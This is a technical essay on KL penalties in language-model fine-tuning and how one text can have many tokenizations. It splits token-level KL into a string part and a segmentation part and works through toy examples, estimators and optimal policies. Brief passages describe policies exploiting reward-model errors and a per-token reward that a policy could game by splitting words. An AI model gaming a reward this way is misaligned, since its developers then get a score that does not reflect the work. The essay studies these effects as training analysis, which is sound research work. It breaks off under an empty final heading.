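# KL penalties for language models when one text has many tokenizations

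## Tokenizers, reference models and the KL penalty

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Developers usually train a general model on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it, adjusting it further toward answers that people prefer or that a checking program accepts. During fine-tuning, many developers apply a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a frozen copy of an earlier version. They usually measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory for comparing two probability distributions.

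Language models produce tokens, which are short chunks of text, and many lists of tokens can spell out the same text.

### Byte-pair encoding

A tokenizer is software that converts text into tokens and back. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues adapted OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

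Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data-compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into smaller units, because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no good way to handle other words, including many German compounds. The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters (bytes, in most tokenizers today). It counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a training text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, merges that pair wherever it occurs in the text, and repeats for a preset number of rounds. The ordered list of merges is enough to tokenize new text.

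From a toy dictionary of four words (*low*, *lowest*, *newer*, *wider*), Sennrich and colleagues obtained four merges. Applied to *lower*, a word outside the dictionary, they work like this, with "·" marking the end of the word:

| Merge applied | Result |
|---|---|
| (start) | l, o, w, e, r, · |
| r + · | l, o, w, e, r· |
| l + o | lo, w, e, r· |
| lo + w | low, e, r· |
| e + r· | low, er· |

The intermediate piece *lo* stays in the final vocabulary, although the tokenizer does not use it in this word. Each merge adds one entry and removes none, so the size of the final vocabulary is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues found the piece *safeguar* in their vocabulary, left over from building *safeguard*, although it no longer occurred as a separate piece anywhere in the training text.

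A text can have several tokenizations because the tokens that are merged into longer ones stay in the vocabulary. Suppose a tokenizer has the merges h + e → he and then T + he → The. It encodes "The" by starting with [T, h, e], merging to [T, he], and ending with the single token [The]. But T, h, e and he are still valid tokens, so [T, he] and [T, h, e] also decode to "The".

### Canonical and non-canonical tokenizations

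Two functions describe a tokenizer. The encoder, enc, takes a string x and returns one token sequence. The decoder, dec, takes any token sequence t and returns a string by concatenating the tokens' texts. Encoding a string and then decoding the result always returns the original string, so dec(enc(x)) = x. Decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result can return a different sequence. For example, enc(dec([T, he])) is [The].

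The sequence enc(x) is the canonical tokenization of x, and any other sequence that decodes to x is non-canonical. A sequence t is therefore canonical exactly when enc(dec(t)) = t. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2's tokenizer. The canonical form of "the" is one token, so [t, he] and [th, e] are both non-canonical. "Thing" is canonically [T, hing], though most people would probably have guessed [Th, ing]. The canonical form is whatever the encoder produces by applying its merge list in order, which is not always the shortest tokenization. For example, "Thinging" is canonically [T, hing, ing], even though [Th, inging] spells the same string with two tokens.

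The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the string. For "Hello, world", Vieira and colleagues count hundreds.

A language model assigns a probability to every one of these. For each position it outputs a distribution over the next token given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product:

$$\pi(t)=\prod_i \pi(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

Here $t_i$ is the i-th token, $t_{<i}$ is everything before it, and an end-of-text marker counts as the last token. Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 0.2 of being [The] and 0.01 of being [T], and gives [he] a probability of 0.05 after [T]. Its output then begins with [The] one time in five and with [T, he] one time in two thousand.

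Developers prepare ordinary training data by running the encoder over text, so every sequence in it is canonical. Fitting this data doesn't require the model to give non-canonical sequences any probability. But the model's last step, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities that are always positive. Every token therefore has some chance at every position, so every non-canonical sequence has some probability, typically a small one.

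### KL divergence and the penalised objective

For two distributions π and ρ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_t \pi(t)\,\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\rho(t)}$$

A model that can only answer yes or no answers yes with probability 0.5 before fine-tuning and 0.8 afterwards. If π is the new model and ρ is the old one, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural; dividing by ln 2 gives 0.278 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. Swapping π and ρ gives 0.223, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense, though practitioners often call it one.

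In fine-tuning, π is the policy, meaning the model under training, and ρ is the reference model, the frozen one (both letters follow Ziegler and colleagues). Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores each with a reward r, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. With the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\left[r(t)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

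Both models also condition on a prompt, which the notation omits. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a policy with a KL divergence of 8 nats from its reference needs 0.8 more expected reward than the reference to reach the same objective value. Because the divergence is averaged over the policy's own samples, the penalty is largest when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model rarely would.

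The main reason for the penalty is that the reward is often an imperfect learned model. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model to predict the picks, and then optimised GPT-2 against it. In the basic version of their method, all four continuations came from ρ, so the reward model learned from the kind of text ρ produces. Nobody had checked its scores on the kind of text that a policy far from ρ would produce. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where r is valid. Their raters judged style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the reward left out altogether.

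*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives the same rationale in terms of a policy exploiting the reward model's errors. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists examples of this in practice: repeated text, sudden switches of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in badly wrong answers.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

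Nobody computes the sum in the definition of KL for a real model. Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks used continuations of only 24 tokens, and with GPT-2's vocabulary there are more than 10<sup>112</sup> of those. What makes the penalty usable is that the sum is an average over the policy's outputs, and samples can estimate an average. The developer draws a response t from the policy, runs both models over the same tokens, and takes the difference in log-probability. Since each model's probability is a product over positions, the logarithm turns it into a sum:

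$$\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\rho(t)}=\sum_i\left[\log\pi(t_i\mid t_{<i})-\log\rho(t_i\mid t_{<i})\right]$$

Suppose the policy gave the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, and the reference model gave them 0.2, 0.25 and 0.9. The log-ratios are 1.10, −0.22 and 0, and their sum, 0.88 nats, is the KL estimate from this one response.

Averaging over many responses gives KL(π‖ρ), and it is worth seeing why a token-by-token sum comes out as a divergence between whole sequences. Hold the tokens before position i fixed. The average of the i-th term, over the policy's choices of the next token, is by definition the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

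$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_{<i}\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid t_{<i})\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid t_{<i})\big)\right]$$

(A response that has already ended contributes nothing at later positions.) So an implementation can apply the penalty at each token and still penalise the divergence over complete token sequences.

The plain log-ratio is called k1. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but it is noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it can be negative, although the true divergence never is. In the yes/no example, a sampled yes gives 0.470 and a sampled no gives −0.916, while the true value is 0.193. A common alternative, k3, uses the inverse ratio, s = ρ/π for the sampled token, and equals s − 1 − ln s. The average of s under the policy is 1, so adding s − 1 doesn't change the mean, and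 the full expression is never negative. With k3, yes gives 0.095 and no gives 0.584. The average is still 0.193, but the standard deviation drops from 0.55 to 0.20.

An unbiased estimate of the penalty can still produce a biased gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's weights. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Differentiating k1 in the loss instead gives a gradient that averages zero, so it does not systematically move the model toward the reference model. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, puts k3 in the loss. That gradient is also biased, although the paper's training runs with it stayed stable.

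Both estimators also depend on where the tokens came from. According to the page on the k3 estimate in the documentation for TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, the estimate is unbiased only if the policy sampled the tokens it scores. The formula still returns a non-negative number for tokens from any other source, so nothing looks wrong, but that number no longer estimates the KL divergence.

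### Training without the penalty

Some recent runs set β to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then makes no reference to the starting model. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the open-weight model of that name, says its developers removed the KL term from reasoning training to speed up improvement. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) also used β = 0 in *Tmax* to train agents that use a computer's command line. Lambert, a co-author, explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that a small penalty had made collapses less severe but had lowered the reward. He also argues that the original motive for the penalty is weaker in these runs because their reward comes from a program that verifies the result, which is much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward.

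"Harder" is probably right, but verifiers are fallible too. Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit their first batch of tasks, and it flagged 76% of them for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. The researchers repaired nearly all of the flagged tasks before the final training.

Other evidence favors keeping the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, compared runs with and without a small penalty (β = 0.005 for the 7-billion-parameter models). Without it, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell sharply, and offline test scores became a poorer guide to success on live tasks. According to Lambert's book, most fine-tuning from human feedback still used a KL penalty to a reference model as of 2026. His lecture also shows a run with β = 0 whose developers kept logging the KL to the reference throughout.

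### Token sequences and text

The penalty therefore compares distributions over token sequences. It treats [The] and [T, he] as separate outcomes, each with its own probability under π and under ρ, although both decode to the same word. Readers see only the decoded string, and most rewards depend only on that string too. Human raters compare texts, a mathematics checker compares the extracted final answer with the correct one, and a coding task runs tests on the files the agent leaves behind. Ziegler and colleagues' reward model is a partial exception because it takes tokens as input, but it was trained on human judgments of text.

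A policy can therefore increase its KL divergence from the reference model by splitting words differently, even if the text itself doesn't change, so the divergence over token sequences can exceed the divergence over texts. How large does this excess get in practice, and does it ever change the model that training produces?

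## Divergence over token sequences and divergence over strings

Separating what a policy writes from how it splits the words requires a probability for the text itself. A language model doesn't output one directly. It assigns probabilities to token sequences, and a string collects the probability of every sequence that decodes to it:

$$\pi(x)=\sum_{t:\,\mathrm{dec}(t)=x}\pi(t)$$

This sum is the string probability, or marginal. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) derive it in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* from the way a model generates text. If we sample a token sequence, decode it, and keep only the characters, π(x) is the probability that we get x. This procedure does not use the encoder, so the canonical tokenization has no special status in the definition.

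In a small example, two models can write only the strings "ab" and "c". Their vocabulary contains the tokens a, b, ab and c, and the canonical tokenization of "ab" is [ab].

| Token sequence | Text | Reference ρ | Policy π |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ab] | ab | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| [a, b] | ab | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| [c] | c | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning has raised the probability of the string "ab" from 0.50 under the reference model ρ to 0.70 under the policy π, which a reader would notice over many samples. It has also changed how the model tokenizes "ab". When generating "ab", the reference model uses two tokens one time in fifty, and the policy does so three times in seven.

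Researchers rarely compute the sum over tokenizations for real text because it takes too much computation. They usually score only the canonical tokenization and use its probability in place of the string's, as described in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) and *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023). *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. This difficulty doesn't affect the definitions, and in the toy example the sum has at most two terms.

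In fine-tuning, π(x) means the probability of the response x given the prompt's particular tokens, and the sum runs only over tokenizations of the response. Fixing the prompt's tokens is not the same as fixing its text. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model put a probability of 0.98 on the token for "one". When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, because GPT-2's usual token for the word includes the space before it, and the new prompt already contained that space. In a fine-tuning run both models receive the same prompt tokens, so the results below hold for each prompt separately and therefore for the average over prompts.

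### Splitting the divergence in two

With string probabilities in hand, the string KL is the ordinary KL formula with strings as the outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{str}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}$$

The relation between the string KL and the token-sequence KL also depends on the probability that a model used tokenization t given that it wrote x. For any t that decodes to x, this is π(t | x) = π(t)/π(x). In the example, π([a, b] | ab) is 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43, and ρ([a, b] | ab) is 0.01/0.50 = 0.02. Therefore π(t) = π(x) π(t | x), which is the probability t would have if the model first chose a text and then a way to split it, though models don't work in that order.

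Start from the token-sequence KL and group the sequences by the string they decode to. Every sequence decodes to exactly one string, so the grouping only reorders the sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{tok}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_x\;\sum_{t:\,\mathrm{dec}(t)=x}\pi(t)\,\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\rho(t)}$$

Now factor both models' probabilities inside the logarithm:

$$\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\rho(t)}=\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}+\log\frac{\pi(t\mid x)}{\rho(t\mid x)}$$

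The log-ratio of the string probabilities is the same for every tokenization of x. It therefore comes out of the inner sum, and what remains inside adds up to π(x):

$$\sum_x\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}\sum_{t:\,\mathrm{dec}(t)=x}\pi(t)=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}=\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{str}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

For the log-ratio of the conditional probabilities, write π(t) as π(x) π(t | x) and take π(x) outside:

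$$\sum_x\pi(x)\sum_{t:\,\mathrm{dec}(t)=x}\pi(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(t\mid x)}{\rho(t\mid x)}$$

The inner sum is the KL divergence between the two models' choices of tokenization for the string x. Adding the two pieces gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{tok}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{str}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

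The last term is the segmentation term.

The result follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, state the rule for any pair of variables with finitely many values. The divergence between two joint distributions equals the divergence on one variable plus the average divergence on the other given the first. A cap on response length makes the set of token sequences finite, so their version covers fine-tuning runs. The derivation applies to byte-pair encoding and to any other tokenizer whose decoder returns one string for each token sequence.

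Vieira and colleagues note in their paper on canonical encodings that common libraries suppress the error when a model's tokens form invalid UTF-8, the standard byte format for text. If the library replaces the invalid bytes with a placeholder, token sequences with different bytes can decode to the same string, and the segmentation term then includes these byte differences too.

Applying the same chain rule to token positions gives the per-token penalty. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the rule then requires the prefixes to come from the first argument of the divergence. Likewise, the segmentation term here averages over strings from the first argument, the policy, so a string that only the reference model would write adds nothing to the term, however differently the two models would tokenize it.

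For "ab" and "c", the token-sequence KL is

$$0.40\ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.49}+0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.01}+0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.50}=-0.081+1.020-0.153=0.786$$

and the string KL is

$$0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.50}+0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.50}=0.2355-0.1532=0.0823$$

The segmentation term should be the difference, 0.704, and we can check this directly. Given "ab", the policy assigns the two tokenizations probabilities of 0.571 and 0.429, while the reference model assigns them 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence between these distributions is 1.005. The string "c" has only one tokenization, so it contributes zero. Since the policy writes "ab" 70% of the time, the average is 0.70 × 1.005 = 0.704. About nine-tenths of the penalty in this example comes from tokenizing "ab" differently from the reference model.

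A token-by-token log of the penalty wouldn't show this. If [a] is always followed by [b] and every response then ends, the whole 0.786 falls on the first token, because the choice between [ab], [a] and [c] determines both the text and its segmentation.

### Why token-sequence KL is never smaller

The segmentation term is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so the token-sequence KL is always at least as large as the string KL.

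By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to the outcomes of two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. Arnon and colleagues state it for randomized functions as well. Decoding is a function that discards the segmentation, so the string KL is at most the token-sequence KL. A program that extracts the final answer from a response discards still more, so the divergence over final answers is at most the string KL.

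Even a very coarse function, such as whether a sampled sequence is canonical, can be informative. In the example, the canonicality rate is 0.70 for the policy and 0.99 for the reference model. The KL divergence between those two yes/no distributions is 0.778, which is a lower bound on the token-sequence KL. The actual token-sequence KL is 0.786.

The inequality also holds for each string. When the policy writes "ab", the log-ratio of the sampled tokens averages 1.342, while the log-ratio of the string probabilities is 0.336. The inequality can fail for a single sample. For example, the token sequence [ab] has a log-ratio of −0.203, which is below 0.336.

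When are the two divergences equal? If the string KL is finite, they are equal exactly when the segmentation term is zero, which means that for every string the policy can write, π(t | x) = ρ(t | x) for all of its tokenizations. Put differently, the ratio π(t)/ρ(t) has to be the same for every tokenization of a given string. To raise "ab" from 0.50 to 0.70 at no segmentation cost, the policy would multiply both of its tokenizations by 1.4, giving [ab] a probability of 0.686 and [a, b] a probability of 0.014. The token-sequence KL would then be 0.082, the same as the string KL. (If the string KL is infinite, the token-sequence KL is infinite too, whatever the segmentation.)

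Equality doesn't require canonical output. Two models that produce only canonical sequences meet the condition, but so do two models that split half their words strangely, as long as they do it with the same probabilities. The segmentation term can also be positive when a policy uses canonical tokenizations more consistently than its reference. If the policy produces "ab" with probability 0.70 and always tokenizes it as [ab], the term is 0.70 × ln(1/0.98) = 0.014. Dropping a tokenization that the reference uses 2% of the time therefore adds far less to the divergence than the 0.704 added by using that tokenization 43% of the time.

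### Three log-ratios for one response

For one sampled response, training code could compute three different numbers that someone might reasonably call "the log-ratio of the response". Let t be the sampled token sequence and x = dec(t) its text. The sampled-token log-ratio is log[π(t)/ρ(t)]. The string log-ratio is log[π(x)/ρ(x)], where π(x) and ρ(x) are each summed over all tokenizations of x. The canonical log-ratio is log[π(enc(x))/ρ(enc(x))], which uses the encoder's tokenization of x regardless of which tokens the policy produced.

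| Sample | Probability under π | Sampled-token log-ratio | String log-ratio | Canonical log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ab] | 0.40 | −0.203 | 0.336 | −0.203 |
| [a, b] | 0.30 | 3.401 | 0.336 | −0.203 |
| [c] | 0.30 | −0.511 | −0.511 | −0.511 |
| Average | | 0.786 | 0.082 | −0.295 |

The plain estimate of the KL penalty, k1, is the log-ratio of the sampled tokens. It is an unbiased estimate of the token-sequence KL, but on average it overestimates the string KL by exactly the segmentation term.

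Better statistics won't remove this excess. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by replacing the log-ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position. In the toy example all the divergence sits at the first token, so their estimator returns 0.786 for every sample, with no noise at all. It is still 0.704 above the string KL. (Their formal definition of KL sums over "strings", but those are strings of symbols from some alphabet. For a model like GPT-2, which they used in their experiments, the symbols are tokens.)

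The string log-ratio is an unbiased estimator of the string KL, because decoding a token sequence sampled from the policy gives a sample from π(x). It is hard to compute, since both probabilities are sums over a huge number of tokenizations.

The canonical log-ratio is easy to compute, and a pipeline can compute it by accident if it stores responses as text and retokenizes them before scoring. It is a biased estimate of both divergences. In the example it averages −0.295, although a KL divergence cannot be negative. Collecting more samples would reduce the variance of this average but not its bias.

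### What goes wrong with canonical scores

Fine-tuning lowered the canonical probabilities of the only two strings, "ab" from 0.49 to 0.40 and "c" from 0.50 to 0.30. These probabilities are not a distribution over strings, because they add up to 0.99 under the reference model and 0.70 under the policy. The remaining probability is on the non-canonical sequence [a, b]. Vieira and colleagues describe such scores as a sub-distribution. The sum of the canonical probabilities is the canonicality rate Z, which is below one whenever the model gives any probability to non-canonical sequences.

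This breaks the standard proof that KL is non-negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log(π/ρ) is at least −log of the average of ρ/π. With string probabilities, the average of ρ/π over the policy's samples is

$$0.70\times\tfrac{0.50}{0.70}+0.30\times\tfrac{0.50}{0.30}=1$$

and −log 1 is zero, so the KL can't be negative. With canonical scores, the policy still writes "ab" 70% of the time and "c" 30% of the time, but the ratios are now 0.49/0.40 and 0.50/0.30. Their average is 1.36, which lowers the floor to −0.306. The actual average of −0.295 is just above it.

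For real models the shortfall varies from one text to the next. Vieira and colleagues give an extreme case, a passage from the WikiText corpus about an actor named Robert Boulter, with odd spacing and several line breaks. GPT-2 gives the canonical tokenization only 2.7% of the string's probability, and three other tokenizations are more likely. Scoring this passage canonically understates its log-probability by ln(1/0.027), or 3.6 nats. Two models' shortfalls cancel in a log-ratio only if they are equally large. Since π(enc(x)) = π(x) π(enc(x) | x), the average canonical log-ratio is

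$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{str}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\mathrm{enc}(x)\mid x)}{\rho(\mathrm{enc}(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

The added term can have either sign. In the example it is 0.70 × ln(0.571/0.98) = −0.378, because the policy uses the canonical tokenization less often than the reference model does. If the two models are swapped, the canonical log-ratio averages 0.357, which is now higher than both the token-sequence KL (0.321) and the string KL (0.087). The canonical log-ratio is therefore not a bound on either KL, and there is no general way to correct it without knowing how the two models split the text.

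Dividing each model's canonical scores by its canonicality rate produces two proper distributions, and the KL divergence between them is 0.012. But these distributions describe what the models would write if one discarded every non-canonical sample, and discarding the [a, b] samples changes how often the policy writes "ab".

The error is harder to notice with k3, the estimator that is never negative. In this example, k3 averages 0.062 on canonical tokenizations, which looks like a plausible divergence. PyTorch's warning about tokens from another source applies here, because these tokens came from the encoder rather than the policy.

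Published comparisons of models use canonical scores too. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) defines the KL divergence between models over texts, but it represents each text as a single token sequence, so the definition ignores other tokenizations of the same text. To map 1,018 models, the researchers scored 10,000 fixed chunks of text with each model. They estimated KL from the variance, across texts, of the difference between two models' log-likelihoods, rather than averaging log-ratios over a model's own samples. This variance can't be negative, and it doesn't change if one model's canonical scores are too low by the same amount on every text. Only a shortfall that varies from text to text can distort it. The method is therefore fairly robust to this error, but strictly speaking it still doesn't estimate the string KL.

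### Extreme cases

If a policy gives [ab] a probability of 0.01, [a, b] a probability of 0.49 and [c] a probability of 0.50, and the reference model is as before, both models write "ab" half the time and "c" half the time, so the string KL is zero. The token-sequence KL is 1.868, all of it from segmentation. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.187 from the policy's reward for a change that has no effect on the text. The canonical log-ratio averages −1.946.

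The segmentation term has no upper limit. If the reference model's probability of [a, b] falls by a factor of ten and the difference moves to [ab], every string keeps the same probability, but the token-sequence KL grows by about 1.13 nats. Another factor of ten adds about the same amount.

The token-sequence KL becomes infinite if the reference model gives zero probability to a tokenization that the policy produces. If the policy is the original one (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and the reference model gives [ab] 0.50, [a, b] zero and [c] 0.50, the string probabilities haven't changed, so the string KL is still 0.082. But the policy produces [a, b] 30% of the time and the reference model never does, and Arnon and colleagues define the KL divergence as infinite in that case. Their chain rule explicitly allows infinite values, so the decomposition still holds, with an infinite segmentation term and a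 finite string KL. The string KL would become infinite only if the reference model gave zero probability to every tokenization of some string that the policy can produce.

Sampled estimates are unreliable here because the KL is infinite. Each sample of [a, b] gives an infinite log-ratio, but about 6% of batches of eight responses contain no [a, b], and in those batches the estimate is finite and negative. The canonical log-ratio is always finite and averages −0.309, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Amini and colleagues assume a finite KL throughout, so their guarantees don't cover this case.

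A softmax doesn't produce exact zeros, so this case requires something that blocks tokens outright, such as a mask that limits the reference model to canonical sequences. The same concern arises when training one model to imitate another. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) assumes that the teacher gives a positive probability to every token the student might produce when it derives the student model's gradient.

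Zero probabilities in the policy cause no problem for the KL itself, but they can bias the k3 estimator. Suppose the policy gives [ab] 0.50, [a, b] zero and [c] 0.50, while the reference model keeps its original probabilities. The string KL is zero and the token-sequence KL is 0.0101, but k3 averages 0.0001, about a hundredth of the true token-sequence value. k3 adds the term ρ/π − 1 to the log-ratio, and Amini and colleagues note that this term averages zero only if the reference model puts no probability on sequences that the policy can't produce. Here the reference model gives [a, b] 0.01, so the term averages −0.01 and cancels nearly all of the divergence.

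## When the best policy is the same under both divergences

The string KL and the token-sequence KL can give most policies very different scores and still have the same best policy. In the "ab"/"c" example, let the reward be 1 for "ab" and 0 for "c", with β = 1. The fine-tuned policy from the example writes "ab" 70% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.70. Under the string KL, its penalty is 0.082 and its score is 0.618. Under the token-sequence KL, its penalty is 0.786 and its score is −0.086, well below the 0.50 that the unchanged reference model gets. But the best possible policy writes "ab" 73.1% of the time and scores 0.620 under either penalty.

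Three assumptions guarantee this agreement:

- The reward depends only on the string, so every tokenization of x earns the same r(x).
- The policy can represent any probability distribution over token sequences.
- The penalty is the KL divergence over complete token sequences.

### The proof

For a fixed prompt, the best policy under the token-sequence KL is

$$\pi^*(t)=\frac{\rho(t)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{C},\qquad C=\sum_t\rho(t)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

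where x = dec(t) and C makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. To see that it is optimal, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log[π\*(t)/ρ(t)] + β log C, and substitute that into the objective:

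$$J(\pi)=\beta\log C-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{tok}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy has no influence on β log C, and the divergence is zero only when π = π\*.

The factor e<sup>r(x)/β</sup>/C is the same for every tokenization of x. Summing π\* over those tokenizations gives π\*(x) = ρ(x) e<sup>r(x)/β</sup>/C, and dividing π\*(t) by π\*(x) gives π\*(t | x) = ρ(t | x). The best policy therefore tokenizes each string with the same probabilities as the reference model, so its segmentation term is zero. Repeating the derivation over strings instead of tokenizations gives the same π\*(x) and C, so both problems have the same best distribution over text.

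The decomposition of the KL explains why. If we take any policy, keep its distribution over strings, and re-split every string in the reference model's proportions, the reward and the string KL stay the same. The segmentation term drops to zero, so no policy can gain by splitting text differently from the reference model.

The string KL doesn't determine the tokenization, since every way of splitting the best strings into tokens gets the same score. The token-sequence KL breaks this tie in favor of the reference model's distribution over tokenizations of each string. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes the same kind of tie among correct answers. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives one correct answer scores as well as a policy that gives many, and the KL term selects the base model's distribution over them.

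For the example, the calculation is short:

| Token sequence | ρ(t) | ρ(t) × e<sup>r</sup> | π\*(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ab] | 0.49 | 1.332 | 0.716 |
| [a, b] | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| [c] | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.859 | 1.000 |

The probability of "ab" rises from 0.50 to 0.731, and its two tokenizations still split it 98 to 2. Both divergences equal 0.111. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) state in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* that, at the optimum, r − β log(π\*/ρ) has the same value for every response to a prompt. This condition is easy to check, and here the value is 0.620 in all three rows.

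*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that reweighting a model by a function of the reward leaves its distribution over outputs with a given reward unchanged. The KL between the original and reweighted models' reward distributions, an even coarser divergence, therefore equals the KL between the models themselves. When the reward depends only on the string, the string KL always lies between the two, so it equals both. The result also applies when developers cap the KL instead of penalising it, because the policy counts the same amount towards the cap whichever divergence they measure.

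### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n sampling changes the output without training the model. The developer draws n responses from the reference model, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward depends only on the text, best-of-n sampling also leaves ρ(t | x) unchanged.

Drawing the n strings first and then a tokenization for each from ρ(t | x) produces the same samples with the same probabilities. The rewards depend only on the strings, so we can pick the winner before drawing any tokenizations, and the winner's tokenization is then an ordinary draw from ρ(t | x). With n = 2, the example model returns "ab" unless both samples are "c", so it returns "ab" with probability 0.75. It returns [a, b] with probability 0.015, which is still 2% of 0.75.

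If the developer breaks ties between samples that read "ab" by keeping the one with fewer tokens, [a, b] is chosen only when no sample is [ab], and its share of "ab" falls to 1.3%. Breaking ties at random, or by keeping the earlier sample, avoids this.

Ties also affect the standard formula for the best-of-n distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, assuming that every output has a different reward. For each output, the formula takes the probability that one sample scores no higher, raises it to the power n, and subtracts the nth power of the probability that one sample scores strictly lower. Applied to token sequences, it gives 0.75 for [ab], 0.75 for [a, b] and 0.25 for [c], which add up to 1.75. Applied to strings, it gives the correct 0.75 and 0.25, and multiplying these by ρ(t | x) gives the correct probabilities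 for the token sequences. The best-of-n policy therefore has the same KL from the reference model over tokens as over text.

### Rewards that count tokens

A length penalty usually counts tokens, so it gives different rewards to different tokenizations of one string. For example, a penalty of 0.1 per token reduces a reward of 1 to 0.9 for [ab] and 0.8 for [a, b]. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of [a, b] against [ab] by e<sup>−0.1/β</sup>. At β = 1, the share of "ab" written in two tokens falls only from 2% to 1.8%.

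The effect grows quickly as β shrinks. If a developer rewards each token with 0.1 to encourage longer answers, then at β = 0.01 the odds of writing "ab" in two tokens rather than one rise by a factor of e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. The best policy then uses two tokens 99.8% of the time, which raises the reward without making the text longer.

Under the string KL, the policy would change the tokenization as much as it could, because doing so would add no penalty. The token-sequence KL at least penalizes the change.

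Some training objectives depend on the number of tokens even without an explicit length term. GRPO's objective, as *A Comedy of Estimators* writes it, divides the reward part for each response by the number of tokens in that response. A correct answer with twice as many tokens therefore gets half the weight in the update, even if the text is the same.

### Penalties that differ from the full-sequence KL

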